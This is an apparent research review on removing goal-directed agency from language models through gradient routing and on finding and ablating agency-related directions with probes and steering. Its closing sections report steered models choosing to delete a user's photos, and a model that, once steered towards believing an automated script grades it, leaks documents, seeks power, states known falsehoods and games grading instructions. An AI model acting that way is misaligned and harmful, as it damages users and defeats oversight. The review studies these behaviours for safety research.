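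Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, gives another chance to apply labels, because the outputs can be labelled before the student learns from them. Routing can in principle cover everything an untrained student learns, but if the student is already a capable model, routing covers only what the teacher adds. Labelling may be harder than with ordinary text, because students often learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and the probabilities at a single point in the text can carry both wanted and unwanted information.

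Jin and colleagues tried to avoid the restriction by moving knowledge after a model had learned it. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Their method, REX, finds the experts that the router selects more often for hazardous text than for general text. It copies these experts and scales down the originals so that they do not compete with the copies. Training then continues on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the copies, while general text updates only the original experts and cannot use the copies. The hazardous knowledge in the originals gets no further reinforcement and gradually fades. Two additional loss terms train the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and keep general tokens away from them.

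In the toy model, this is like starting from *a* = 1, cutting *a* to 0.5 to create an error again, and letting routed steps fill *b*. Deleting *b* then leaves whatever remains in *a*. REX leaves a similar residue, because some hazardous knowledge survives in the original experts and some is in parameters that the relocation never changes. Jin and colleagues therefore finish with a light round of post-hoc unlearning. In one model with 35 billion parameters, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48 points, so the timing restriction is less absolute for knowledge than the toy model implies. Agency would be a harder case for REX because the relocation freezes all the attention heads, and a model that acts on a goal stated in its prompt presumably needs attention to carry that goal to later tokens.

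How much the restriction matters also depends on which aspect of agency a developer wants to remove. If models become goal-directed mostly after pretraining, as Bengio and colleagues' criterion implies, adapters could capture much of the tendency to pursue goals as it forms, even in a model that had already learned to plan.

Cloud and colleagues draw a similar distinction between capabilities and dispositions. They suspect that dispositions are easier to localize, since a hacker and a security researcher share most of their skills but use them differently. Deleting a disposition is riskier than deleting a capability, because the remaining parts must control behaviour in situations that the deleted part used to handle, and their training doesn't ensure that they will do it well. Further training might repair the behaviour, but it might also bring the disposition back, so Cloud and colleagues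 would restrict it to something such as a small set of carefully labelled examples.

If developers instead routed agency during pretraining, the separation would have to last through the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a text predictor into a product. Roland and colleagues do not know whether such training would reinforce or erode the separation.

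## How well does gradient routing remove knowledge when labels are incomplete?

If a developer could label every unwanted example, leaving those examples out of the training data would remove a capability about as well as gradient routing, and it would be simpler. But no one can label billions of documents perfectly, and both filtered and routed models learn from the unwanted examples that the labeller missed. In a routed model, most of that learning ends up in the part that the developer will delete, if absorption works.

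Researchers have tested this by hiding labels and by using classifiers that make mistakes. They removed story topics, a language and some scientific knowledge, all of which are much easier to label than agency.

### Stories about trees

The first test, in 2024, used the 28-million-parameter story model, and the forget set was every story that mentioned trees or forests. Cloud and colleagues trained the model repeatedly, labelling a different proportion of the forget stories each time and treating the unlabelled ones as retain stories. They then measured how much each removal method raised the loss on forget stories, and how much of that rise remained after retraining on 64 forget stories.

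The experiment compared Expand, Route, Ablate with data filtering, with a DEMix model whose forget expert was deleted after training, and with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). RMU takes a model trained on all the data and fine-tunes it until its internal representations of the text it should forget are scrambled.

Whenever some labels were missing, routing raised the forget loss more than any other method, including filtering, the usual gold standard, both before and after retraining. DEMix, which shows no absorption, failed unless every label was present. With complete labels, RMU produced the highest forget loss, but retraining undid most of it, and filtering withstood retraining best. Routing only matched RMU after retraining, once Cloud and colleagues had corrected for the general damage that routing does. Applying RMU to a routed model worked better than either method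 alone.

The general damage was considerable. Loss on the retain stories rose in proportion to the amount of data the researchers had routed. They also trained a control model with the same extra neurons but no routing. Deleting those neurons had almost no effect, so routing had moved something into the extra neurons of the routed model.

Samples of the models' writing suggest that the routed model lost some of its ability to write about trees but kept some knowledge of them. Given an opening about a big oak tree, a model that had never trained on forget stories wrote fluently about an oak tree called Bob who goes to the store for thread, so it apparently had no knowledge of what an oak tree was. The routed model's continuation mentioned birds, squirrels and a branch, but was badly ungrammatical. In a story that had nothing to do with trees, the routed model had the characters find a lost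 toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy". It seems to have retained the information that a tree belonged there but been unable to write the word. Cloud and colleagues printed only two samples per model for each opening, so this is weak evidence, but it shows how a model can have a high forget loss and still keep some of the relevant associations.

### Twenty words of virology

Cloud and colleagues then trained a larger, 0.7-billion-parameter model on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text and half of the biology texts that accompany WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. They labeled only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA", "influenza" and "vaccine", and routed these to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

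Deleting those neurons harmed the model on ordinary web text at least as much as on biology texts. The loss on biology texts rose by 1.687, from about 2.60 to 4.28, and the loss on ordinary web text rose by 1.939, from about 2.93 to 4.86.

The difference appeared only after two further rounds of training. The researchers first repaired the model with 32 steps on web text, while keeping the deleted neurons deleted. Then they tried to restore the virology knowledge with 20 steps on two of the biology texts, and recorded the lowest loss the model reached. The biology loss was 0.182 above its original value and the web loss 0.032 above. Since the loss is an average of −log *p*, the model typically gave the right token a probability about 17% lower than before on biology and 3% lower on web text. When they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, the increase in biology loss was still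 0.171. The effect had therefore spread well beyond the labelled words, as absorption predicts.

The effect is modest, though, and the experiment lacked the control that Cloud and colleagues had used for the tree stories. Retraining a damaged model on web text will presumably restore its performance on web text faster than on biology, wherever the damage was, so deleting 80 neurons per layer from a model without routing might also have produced some gap. The experiment also had no model trained on filtered data to show how large the gap would be if the virology knowledge were really gone.

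### Spanish, with some of the labels hidden

Shilov and colleagues designed SGTM, the variant that masks parameters, to handle mislabelled data. They used Claude 3 Haiku to translate simple English stories into Spanish, trained a 64-million-parameter model on both languages, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In successive runs, they hid the labels on a growing share of the Spanish stories.

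A model can get a very high loss on Spanish by giving every Spanish word a tiny probability, even if it retains what it learned about how the words fit together. To stop this from inflating the results, the team trained a set of corrections to the finished model's output probabilities before measuring the loss. With such a correction, the removal might have looked less thorough in the story model that could not write "tree".

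Filtering deteriorated quickly when the filter missed even a few Spanish stories, while SGTM deteriorated much more slowly. At every rate of missing labels above zero, SGTM removed more Spanish than either filtering or the 2024 version of gradient routing. With 1% of the labels missing, its loss on Spanish almost equalled that of a model that had never seen the language. The SGTM model was somewhat worse at English, finishing with roughly the English loss that the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

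Real classifiers also flag harmless text. Shilov and colleagues simulated the full range of both kinds of error. SGTM removed more knowledge of Spanish than filtering did unless the classifier caught every Spanish story, and its advantage was especially large when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of them. Its English was worse than the filtered model's in most of these cases, but the gap narrowed as the classifier got worse. Filtering discards the English that the classifier flags by mistake, whereas SGTM still trains on it.

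### How much leaks into the rest of the network

These results are consistent with absorption, but they don't show how much the remaining parameters learned from the unlabelled Spanish. To estimate that, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English plus varying amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's Spanish loss. They could then convert any Spanish loss into the amount of Spanish text an ordinary model would need to reach it.

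One SGTM model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, a fifth of its Spanish data. After deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Its leakage is 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.007. A filtered model has a leakage of 1 by definition, because it learns from unlabelled text in the ordinary way.

In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters. The forget part had one attention head and 64 neurons per layer at every size, so the larger models leaked less despite devoting a smaller share of their parameters to Spanish. Shilov and colleagues contrast this drop in leakage with data poisoning, where a roughly constant number of bad documents is enough to influence models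 of very different sizes. If the documents a filter misses behave like poisoned ones, filters have to become more accurate as models grow.

The leakage measurements are the best evidence so far that absorption happens, but the exact figures warrant caution. The team measured leakage without the correction to output probabilities, so some of the high Spanish loss may be superficial and the true leakage a little higher. Spanish is also an unusually favourable case because many of its tokens never occur in the English stories, so the network can easily tell the two languages apart and use separate features for each.

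Shilov and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. They took a model trained with complete labels, gave it new Spanish and English examples with all masks switched off, and calculated how strongly each example would update each part of the network, relative to the size of that part's parameters. Spanish examples would mostly update the forget part, and would update it much more strongly than English examples would, as absorption requires.

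In the rest of the network, though, gradients from Spanish were almost as large as gradients from English, which is hard to reconcile with the tiny leakage. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, and they leave that for future work. The measurement is also relative, and the forget part is so small that a large relative change there could accompany a bigger absolute change elsewhere. Because the model had already trained with complete labels, the experiment shows how a network with separated knowledge responds to a new example, but not how that separation forms when many labels are missing.

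### Biology in Wikipedia

The Wikipedia experiment was more realistic because nobody hid any labels. Wikipedia's own classifier assigned each article to its most likely topic, and the biology articles, 3.7% of the text, became the forget set. An article about a drug or a coral reef also contains biology, but the classifier may well assign it to medicine or the environment. The labels were therefore systematically incomplete, as a real developer's would be.

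Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models had 254 million parameters and trained for the same number of steps. To make the losses comparable, the researchers calculated how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach each one. The table shows how far this fell short of the compute used in the ordinary model's full training. Negative figures mean a model did better than the ordinary one.

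| Text used for testing | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge. After deletion, its model had as much as an ordinary model has 1% of the way through training, compared with 5% for the weak filter. The rise in loss was spread across the biology text rather than concentrated in a few words. But Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the filters were already very effective here. They argue that filtering would perform worse in a frontier model, which might learn a lot from the few examples the filter misses.

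On general knowledge, the SGTM model did as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute. The paper's introduction and one later passage give 6% for the same comparison. A developer who chose SGTM over a filter would give up more than that, because the filtered models used the steps they saved to train on other articles and finished ahead of the ordinary model. Their results were equivalent to training an ordinary model with 1.10 times the compute for the weak filter and 1.15 times for the strict one, compared with 0.95 times for SGTM.

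The middle row matters most for agency. SGTM lost 38% on medicine, chemistry and the environment, even though a tenth of the articles on those subjects carried the retain label and so trained the remaining parameters without the forget part. Some of this loss was intended, since medical articles should be harder to predict without knowledge of biology. Even the weak filter lost 7%, and a perfect one would have lost more. But absorption could also have drawn ordinary medical knowledge into the forget part, and a loss averaged over whole articles can't separate this from the intended loss. Still, for any given loss on these neighbouring subjects, SGTM had removed more biology than either filter.

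The 2024 version of gradient routing did badly on the same task. Its final losses on both biology and other subjects were about the same as the weak filter's a fifth of the way through training. When Shilov and colleagues let biology articles update some of the shared parameters in SGTM, general performance improved, but the overall trade-off became worse than with filtering. So the result depends heavily on how strictly the masks keep the forget text from updating the rest of the network.

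### Four domains and half the labels

Roland and colleagues tested gradient routing on larger models than either of the earlier teams had. They report results for GRAM, their method with removable modules, as compute ratios. While an ordinary baseline model trains on all the data, they measure its loss on each domain about 100 times and fit a curve that gives the loss after *s* steps:

L(*s*) = A(*s* + *s*₀)^(−α)

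A, *s*₀ and α are constants chosen to fit the measurements. Turning the curve around gives the number of baseline steps that corresponds to any loss ℓ:

*s* = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − *s*₀

The compute ratio is the amount of training the baseline needs to reach the tested model's loss, divided by the amount in the baseline's full training run. Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline's loss on virology is 2.6 after 6,000 steps and 2.5 at the end of training, after 10,000. A model with a virology loss of 2.6 then has a compute ratio of 0.6. Developers want a ratio near 1 for capabilities they mean to keep and a low ratio for those they mean to remove.

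The ratio for a removed domain never gets close to zero in practice, because a model never trained on virology papers can still predict much of their grammar and general vocabulary. In Roland and colleagues' small test on children's stories, the average ratio on a removed topic was 0.78 with data filtering and 0.77 with GRAM.

In the main experiment, where labels were complete, the researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of the four sensitive domains. GRAM did about as well as filtering the unwanted text out of the training data, both on general text and on the domains it kept, and it removed the other domains about as thoroughly. A simpler method, which trains an ordinary model on filtered data and then adds a separate adapter for each domain, also roughly matched filtering. The main advantage of gradient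 routing over filtering was that one training run produced models that would otherwise have needed five runs.

GRAM did combine domains better than adapters. With all four modules switched on, it was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never been trained with all four on. The adapters interfered with one another. Developers can also turn a GRAM module partly on. As they turn it up, the model's capability in that module's domain rises towards the baseline's level, while its general performance stays the same. This would be useful in a module for agency, if anyone could build one, because many users would want less agency rather than none.

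Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion. GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size, and the compute ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew. The team suspects that small models mostly learn general features of language, which transfer to any subject, while larger models learn more domain-specific knowledge and so lose more when a domain is removed. They did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. The 5-billion-parameter model scored unexpectedly high on the retained domain, probably because the team changed how it accumulated gradients.

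Roland and colleagues point out in their summary of the work that larger models remain better than smaller ones at the removed domains, such as virology, in absolute terms. The ratio falls because larger models are further behind a baseline that has also improved a great deal.

GRAM differed most from the alternatives when the researchers randomly erased the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and the adapter method treated the unlabelled half as general text, so models trained with them still learned virology from it. With its modules removed, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed domains, compared with 0.85 for each of the other two methods. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly below their 0.99.

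GRAM's score of 0.60 with half the labels is probably close to the best available. In a separate test at 200 million parameters, the adapter method with complete labels scored 0.61 on removed domains, and its shared parameters had never trained on those domains. The comparison is rough, because the half-labelled models had 400 million parameters and much smaller modules than those in the main experiment, but it suggests that missing half the labels made GRAM's removal only slightly worse.

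Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, wrote in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it had not applied the method to any production model and was not sure it ever would. It added that some capabilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

### What would a labeller mark?

Agency may well be entangled in that way, and it is also hard to label. Virology papers, by contrast, are easy to recognise because they appear in known archives and use words that are rare elsewhere. Roland and colleagues examined a few sentences token by token and found that deleting the virology module mainly worsened the model's predictions of words such as "latency", "expression" and "viral". It barely affected grammar and ordinary vocabulary.

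For some kinds of knowledge, a developer doesn't need to judge what a text is about. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that isolates knowledge by source, such as a particular article. Developers can label sources easily by recording where they got each document. The method caused no measurable loss of accuracy on four general benchmarks, averaging 0.560 against 0.555 for a standard model of the same size.

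But examples of agency aren't confined to one kind of text. People make plans in thrillers, in comments on computer code and in conversations about moving house. A word list would not pick these out, because whether the words describe a plan often depends on something several pages earlier. For example, "She left the window open" may describe housekeeping in one story and preparation for a burglary in another.

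A developer could route whole passages instead, but a passage that shows someone carrying out a plan also teaches the model many other things. The burglary story might contain useful information about locks, insurance and how people talk when they are nervous. Under full masking, everything the model learns from the story goes into the part that will be deleted. The model will learn much of the same information from other texts, so the loss is tolerable if the labelled share of the data is small. Biology was 3.7% of the Wikipedia text, and the four GRAM domains together were about 1% of the GRAM training text. No one seems to have measured how much of a normal training corpus shows somebody pursuing a goal, but it must be far more than that. Routing the tree stories, which were a fifth of the data, already did obvious damage to everything else.

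Developers could automate the labelling. A classifier might estimate how strongly each token or passage expresses planning, and the training code could route higher-scoring text more strongly. Developers could also ask another language model for labels, or train a simple detector on the activations of the model being trained. All of these methods require a definition of agency, and their labels are likely to be inaccurate. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. A classifier for motives is unlikely to do better.

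The topic closest to agency in any of these experiments is probably "A Deadline or Time Limit", a category of children's story that Roland and colleagues removed from their small model. GRAM's compute ratio on it was 0.61, against 0.65 for filtering. They gave the model an opening about a boy who has ten minutes left before a fireworks display. With the module on, the clock ticked down as he lit a firework, while with the module off, he set up his firework in the yard without any hurry. So routing can remove a fairly abstract theme, given clean labels on whole stories. Turning the module off removed the time pressure, but the boy still had an aim and took steps towards it.

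### Would absorption fill the gaps?

The hope is that imperfect labels would be enough to remove agency. A developer could label only the clearest examples, such as transcripts of software agents at work, and absorption would draw what the model learns from subtler, unlabelled examples into the deletable part. This would be especially valuable because agency pervades human writing, so filtering out every trace of it would leave hardly anything to train on. With routing, the model could train on everything, and the developer could then delete the part where the labelled examples had concentrated agency.

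The strongest results come from labels that were missing at random. When Roland and colleagues hid half of their labels, the labelled virology papers and Spanish stories were just like the unlabelled ones, so features learned from one half would be useful on the other. A person or classifier labelling agency would miss particular kinds of example, catching an agent that books a flight but overlooking a courtier who flatters a rival for ten years. Ward and colleagues distinguish random from systematic errors in their work on reward hacking, where the monitors that supply the labels have systematic blind spots. Roland and colleagues list non-random errors among their open questions.

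There is some evidence that absorption works even when the labels systematically miss certain kinds of text. Routing the 20 virology words also affected the loss on other words in the biology texts. Routing "California" to one part of the model also put "Oregon" there, though "Oregon" had no label. In Wikipedia, SGTM removed more biology than a filter with the same labels, even though the unlabelled biology was concentrated in certain kinds of article. In all three cases, though, the labelled and unlabelled text shared a subject and much of its vocabulary. The texts about the flight booking and the patient courtier share neither, so absorption would depend on whether the model uses the same features for pursuing a goal in both.

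If the features are shared, the 38% loss on medicine and related subjects is the more worrying result, because the abilities closest to agency are ones that people want, such as drawing up a project plan or checking a proof. Giving some examples of these tasks a retain label would protect them, but the developer would have to be confident that none of the examples contained the kind of agency being removed. That may be hard with project plans, which are a rather pure example of working towards a goal.

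Larger models might leak less, but the evidence is limited. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, and no one has measured it in larger models. The GRAM runs went up to 5 billion parameters but used complete labels, so they don't show whether absorption improves with scale. The half-labelled test used only one model size.

Nearly all these experiments measure how well a model predicts text. This is a reasonable proxy for knowledge of virology, since a model that predicts virology papers badly probably doesn't know much virology, but it is a poor proxy for agency. A model might predict a schemer's next move very well without having any aims, and a model that is bad at writing schemers might still pursue whatever goal a user puts in its prompt. To test for agency, researchers would have to measure what a model does, which requires a model that can carry out tasks.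 The Wikipedia models were too small to give meaningful results even on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

A useful first experiment would therefore need a model large enough to act as an agent. Researchers could label only the transcripts of tool use in its training data, leave plans in stories and dialogue unlabelled, and delete the routed part after training. They could then compare its behaviour on goal-directed tasks with that of a second model, trained and ablated the same way but with the same number of labels spread at random over every kind of agentic text. If the two behaved alike, absorption would have carried over from tool use to the other kinds of text. If the first still pursued goals and the second did not, developers would need to label examples of every kind of agentic text.

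## Can goal-directed behaviour be found and ablated in a model already trained?

Gradient routing works best when it starts before a model learns the thing to be removed. To make an already trained model less agentic, researchers have to find the parts that produce goal-directed behaviour, wherever training put them, and remove them. Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network do, have tools for both steps. They have found directions in a model's activations that make it act on its own more often. But no known experiment has stopped a model from pursuing goals by deleting such a direction.

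### Finding a target

The simplest method is to run the model on two sets of texts that differ in the property of interest, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one set's average from the other's. The difference is a direction in activation space that points from one set's average to the other's. To look for agency, a researcher might compare transcripts in which an assistant carries out a task with transcripts in which it only explains how to do it.

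The direction found for a concept depends heavily on the comparison texts. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 open-weight models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for sentences about several kinds of pain, including grief and humiliation, and subtracted the average for control sentences about fear, anger, bad events, painless sensations and neutral matters. This pain direction had a cosine similarity of 0.21 with the direction for negative emotion (1 means that two directions coincide, 0 that they are at right angles). When they contrasted both pain and negative emotion with neutral sentences alone, the similarity rose to 0.77. The same model can therefore yield a fairly specific pain direction or one that mostly represents feeling bad. An "agency direction" would presumably depend just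 as much on whether the comparison texts were idle chat, expert advice or stories.

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. It computes *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the activation vector and *w* and *b* are fitted to labelled examples. The vector *w* is also a direction in activation space, so a researcher can add it to the activations or remove it from them.

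A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, often called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, but the labels can mislead. In three models, Tagliabue and colleagues picked out 110 features that repeatedly separated sentences about pain from control sentences, but none tracked pain reliably. Of seven features whose labels mentioned pain, only one activated.

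Neuron attribution estimates how much each neuron contributes to a behaviour. The direct test is to switch a neuron off and measure the change, but large models have so many neurons that researchers often rank them first with a method that takes less compute. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) ranks neurons by how much their activations vary across the forget set. This takes one pass over the data and no training. It finds neurons whose activations vary widely on the forget set, though many of them may vary just as much on other data.

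Apart from switching neurons off, all these methods find correlations, whereas activation patching tests for causes. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts and copies some activations from the first run into the second. If the second run's output changes to match the first's, the copied activations carried information that the model was using.

### Making the cut

Zero ablation can make a neuron seem more important than it is, because the neuron may rarely output zero in normal use, and setting it to zero then disrupts later layers with inputs that did not occur in training. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over ordinary text, which removes information specific to the current text but keeps the output at its usual level. Pruning permanently deletes the parameters.

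Projecting out a direction can also damage useful features that overlap with it. With *d* as the unwanted unit vector, the projection is again

h′ = h − (h·d)d

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, with *h* = (3, 4) and an unwanted direction *d* = (1, 0). Ablating *d* removes the component *h*·*d* = 3 and leaves *h*′ = (0, 4). Suppose the model also represents its place in a proof along the direction *u* = (0.6, 0.8). A later layer that reads this feature gets *h*·*u* = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 before the ablation and *h*′·*u* = 3.2 after it.

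The loss of 1.8 is (*h*·*d*)(*d*·*u*), or 3 × 0.6, so it depends on how active the unwanted direction was and how much the two directions overlap. Mean ablation, which replaces *h*·*d* with its average over ordinary text, loses less here. If that average is 2, the result is (2, 4) and the useful feature reads 4.4.

Directions for related capabilities overlap far more than random directions do. In a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, which is too small to matter much. If two directions have cosine *c*, projecting out one removes a share *c*² of the other's squared length. For pain and negative emotion, that share is 4% with the careful controls and 59% with the neutral ones.

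The experimenter can also build the projection into the parameters, by changing every matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

No component can then write along *d*, and the model needs no extra code when it runs.

Most of the experiments closest to agency use steering rather than ablation. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, giving *h* + α*d*. This can show that the direction is enough to produce a behaviour, but not that the model relies on the direction when it produces the behaviour without steering. Ablation helps only if the model does rely on it.

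### Reading the goal from the activations

When Arghal and colleagues moved the goal in their mazes, GPT-OSS-20B's moves followed it. To test whether the model also represents the goal internally, they recorded the residual stream at three layers, at the last few tokens before the model began to reason and again just before it answered. They then used a probe to predict what a cell contained from one of these recordings and the cell's coordinates.

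A small neural network probe correctly classified roughly 70% of cells, reaching 75.7% on 11×11 grids. It recognised the goal's cell in 83–99% of cases, depending on grid size, but also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal. Its single best prediction for the position of the goal or the marker was still less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

These maps can help distinguish mistakes caused by poor skill from those caused by weak goal-directedness. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58% were optimal on the decoded one. This is consistent with the model heading for the goal with a mistaken picture of the maze. Some of the agreement may be luck, though, because two of the four moves are often optimal where walls are sparse, so some wrong moves would count as optimal even on a bad map.

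The team also trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once, so that it could not work out later moves from earlier ones. It got the first move right 66% of the time using activations recorded after the model had reasoned, and 41.5% using those recorded before, compared with 25% for guessing. Evidence of longer plans was weaker. Using the activations from before reasoning, the decoder got the first five moves exactly right in 7.3% of cases. That is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but far from enough to identify a plan that one could find and delete.

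Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes its map non-linearly, because a linear probe got only 39.1% of cells right on the 11×11 grids. A non-linear encoding would make projection harder, since no single direction would hold the goal's position, but the probe's low accuracy can't establish it. The linear probe adds a score for the activations to a score for the coordinates, so it ranks the cells in the same order whatever the activations are, and could not have located a moving goal however the model encoded it. Probes trained to predict the distance to the goal don't have this problem, and there the linear ones did about as well as the neural networks, with average errors of 3.1 to 3.4 steps compared with 2.7 to 3.2.

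To test whether the model uses any of this information, the researchers applied activation patching. They altered 7×7 grids by moving the marker or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both the original and the altered version. Then they copied activations from the model's run on one version into its run on the other, one layer at a time. The model's move never changed in 456 attempts, but it did change when they copied the activations at all layers together.

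That success is weak evidence of where the relevant information is stored, because replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is close to giving it the other grid. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across layers. The written reasoning may also contribute to the failures, since the model has usually settled on a move by the end of it, and later layers can read the choice again from the text. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and they tested only three layers individually. Still, deleting the goal's position from the layer where a probe reads it best would probably not stop the model from moving towards the goal.

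### Asking or acting

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) comes closer to the sort of agency that worries people. Yap looked for five traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (here, willingness to try new approaches and tolerate uncertainty) and deference. For each trait, Yap wrote pairs of prompts, one meant to bring it out and the other to suppress it, and trained a linear probe on the SAE features that the prompts activated. Yap then used the SAE's dictionary to convert the probe's weights into a direction in the residual stream.

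Yap added multiples of these directions while the model worked on 50 simulated tasks, in which it could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user a question. Without the added directions, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user.

Adding twice the autonomy vector reduced the model's questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The increase in other tool calls is a large effect, about one standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 1.43). Almost half of the calls ran code, which the model never did without steering. At five times the vector, the model stopped calling tools altogether.

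The probes for two other traits, tool-use eagerness and risk calibration, used the same SAE at the same layer and predicted their labels almost equally well (R² of 0.792 and 0.795, where 1 is perfect), but their directions were nearly at right angles. Steering with three times the tool-use vector raised the average number of tool calls, excluding questions, from 0.30 to 4.00. The effect size was only 0.39, so a few runs with many web searches must account for much of the rise. The risk vector mostly stopped the model from using tools. At its best setting, 70% of tasks had no tool call, compared with 38% without steering.

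Yap concludes that the risk probe found a pattern that accompanies the trait but does not help cause it. This may well be right, and the general warning certainly is, but the contrast is less clear than Yap suggests. The summary of results lists the risk vector's effect on calls other than questions as 0.00, while the full matrix of effects lists it as 0.26 at twice the vector, and lists an effect of 0.40 on the measure of risk-taking itself.

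All five vectors made the model ask less, including the one for deference. The deference result is less surprising given that its prompts were about following instructions literally and not challenging the user. Yap takes this shared effect as evidence for one "agency axis" that runs from deferring to the user to acting alone.

The evidence that goal-directed behaviour can be found and ablated in a trained model is weak. Yap's autonomy score counts every run without a question as autonomous, even if the model did nothing. The biggest effects on that score, 1.29 each, came from the persistence and risk vectors, which mainly suppressed tool calls. Yap acknowledges that the scores partly overlap by design. The experiment also had no random vectors for comparison, so any sufficiently strong disturbance might have reduced the number of questions.

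Even if the axis is real, it describes behaviour and may not correspond to a single direction in the residual stream. No two of the five vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086, although most of them belong to different layers, which makes them hard to compare. If several directions can push the model towards acting, deleting one leaves the rest. Yap only added the vectors and never tried deleting one, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of them can make the model less inclined to act than it already is.

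The effect vanished when Yap added the autonomy vector only while the model was writing its reply (*d* = 0.02 with the vector doubled). Whether the model asks or acts seems to be determined while it processes the prompt, so a safeguard that ablated the direction only during generation would have come too late in this model. Other models may differ, because most of this model's layers carry a running memory forward from token to token, which ordinary transformers lack.

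### A direction that steers but can be deleted harmlessly

Pain is not agency, but Tagliabue and colleagues both steered with their direction and deleted it, which makes theirs the most informative comparison available.

Their steering strongly affected the model's choices. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B to stop it from reciting that it has no feelings, then gave it a choice between two buttons. One deleted the user's poems and photos of their children, and the other flipped a switch connected to nothing. Unsteered, the model never chose deletion. It chose deletion 75% of the time with the pain direction added, and 13% of the time with a random direction of the same length. They later tested 100 more random directions on four such choices. The typical random direction produced harmful choices in 5–21% of trials, and the pain direction did so in 76–94%. On each of the four choices, at most five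 of the 100 random directions matched the pain direction.

A further test suggests that the steered model had not acquired a destructive goal, although an experimenter who counted only its harmful choices could easily conclude that it had. When the researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the model named the harmful one in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts, so it apparently tended to choose that button whatever the question. It also pressed a free button for relieving its pain less often than the unsteered model did.

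To ablate the pain direction, Tagliabue and colleagues projected it out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, then confirmed that the activations no longer had any component along it. This check mattered because some other versions of the procedure reduced the component by only about 40%. They then gave the models 100 conversations of the kinds that had activated the direction most, in which a user insulted, rejected or gaslit the model.

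Removing the pain direction left the replies essentially unchanged in 24 of the 25 models. The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, which responded to hostility as if it were a joke in 26 of 100 replies with two versions of the direction removed, and in none with the direction intact or a random direction removed.

Adding a direction can therefore have a dramatic effect even when removing it has almost none. One explanation is that the models do not rely on it. But the researchers point out that their models showed no distress even before the ablation. The models mostly agreed with the user or said that AI has no feelings, so the ablation had little to remove.

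The maze with the locked door would be a better test of agency, since GPT-OSS-20B reached the exit every time. If it still reached the exit after a deletion, the result would be much harder to dismiss.

### Changing one belief and getting several behaviours

The forum post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* shows that steering a model towards a seemingly narrow target can change much else about it. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one stated that a script would verify the answer and the other that a human would evaluate it. The researchers took the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt and added it to the model's activations at one layer.

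Steering the model towards the automated grader made it more willing to kill a character in one simulated scenario and to leak documents in another. In text adventures it sought more power and did more physical harm, though it deceived and manipulated less. It also gave more answers it knew to be false, and judges rated it less agreeable. Its general skills changed much less. Steering in either direction slightly lowered its score on competition mathematics, and its coding benchmark scores did not differ significantly between the two directions.

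They interpret this as the model shifting between personas it learned for different settings. A simpler possibility is that the model infers what a grader would reward, but it is hard to see why a grading script would reward killing someone.

A commenter rebuilt the vector and split it into two parts. One distinguished a machine grader from a human one, and the other distinguished marking for correctness from rating overall quality. Violence and leaking followed the second part more closely, while gaming the grading instructions, falsehoods and personality followed the first. So what looked like a single belief was a mixture of two, with different effects. The whole vector had almost no overlap (a cosine of 0.02) with a direction the commenter built by contrasting ruthless instructions with ethical ones, so an engineer inspecting it for ruthlessness would have judged it harmless.

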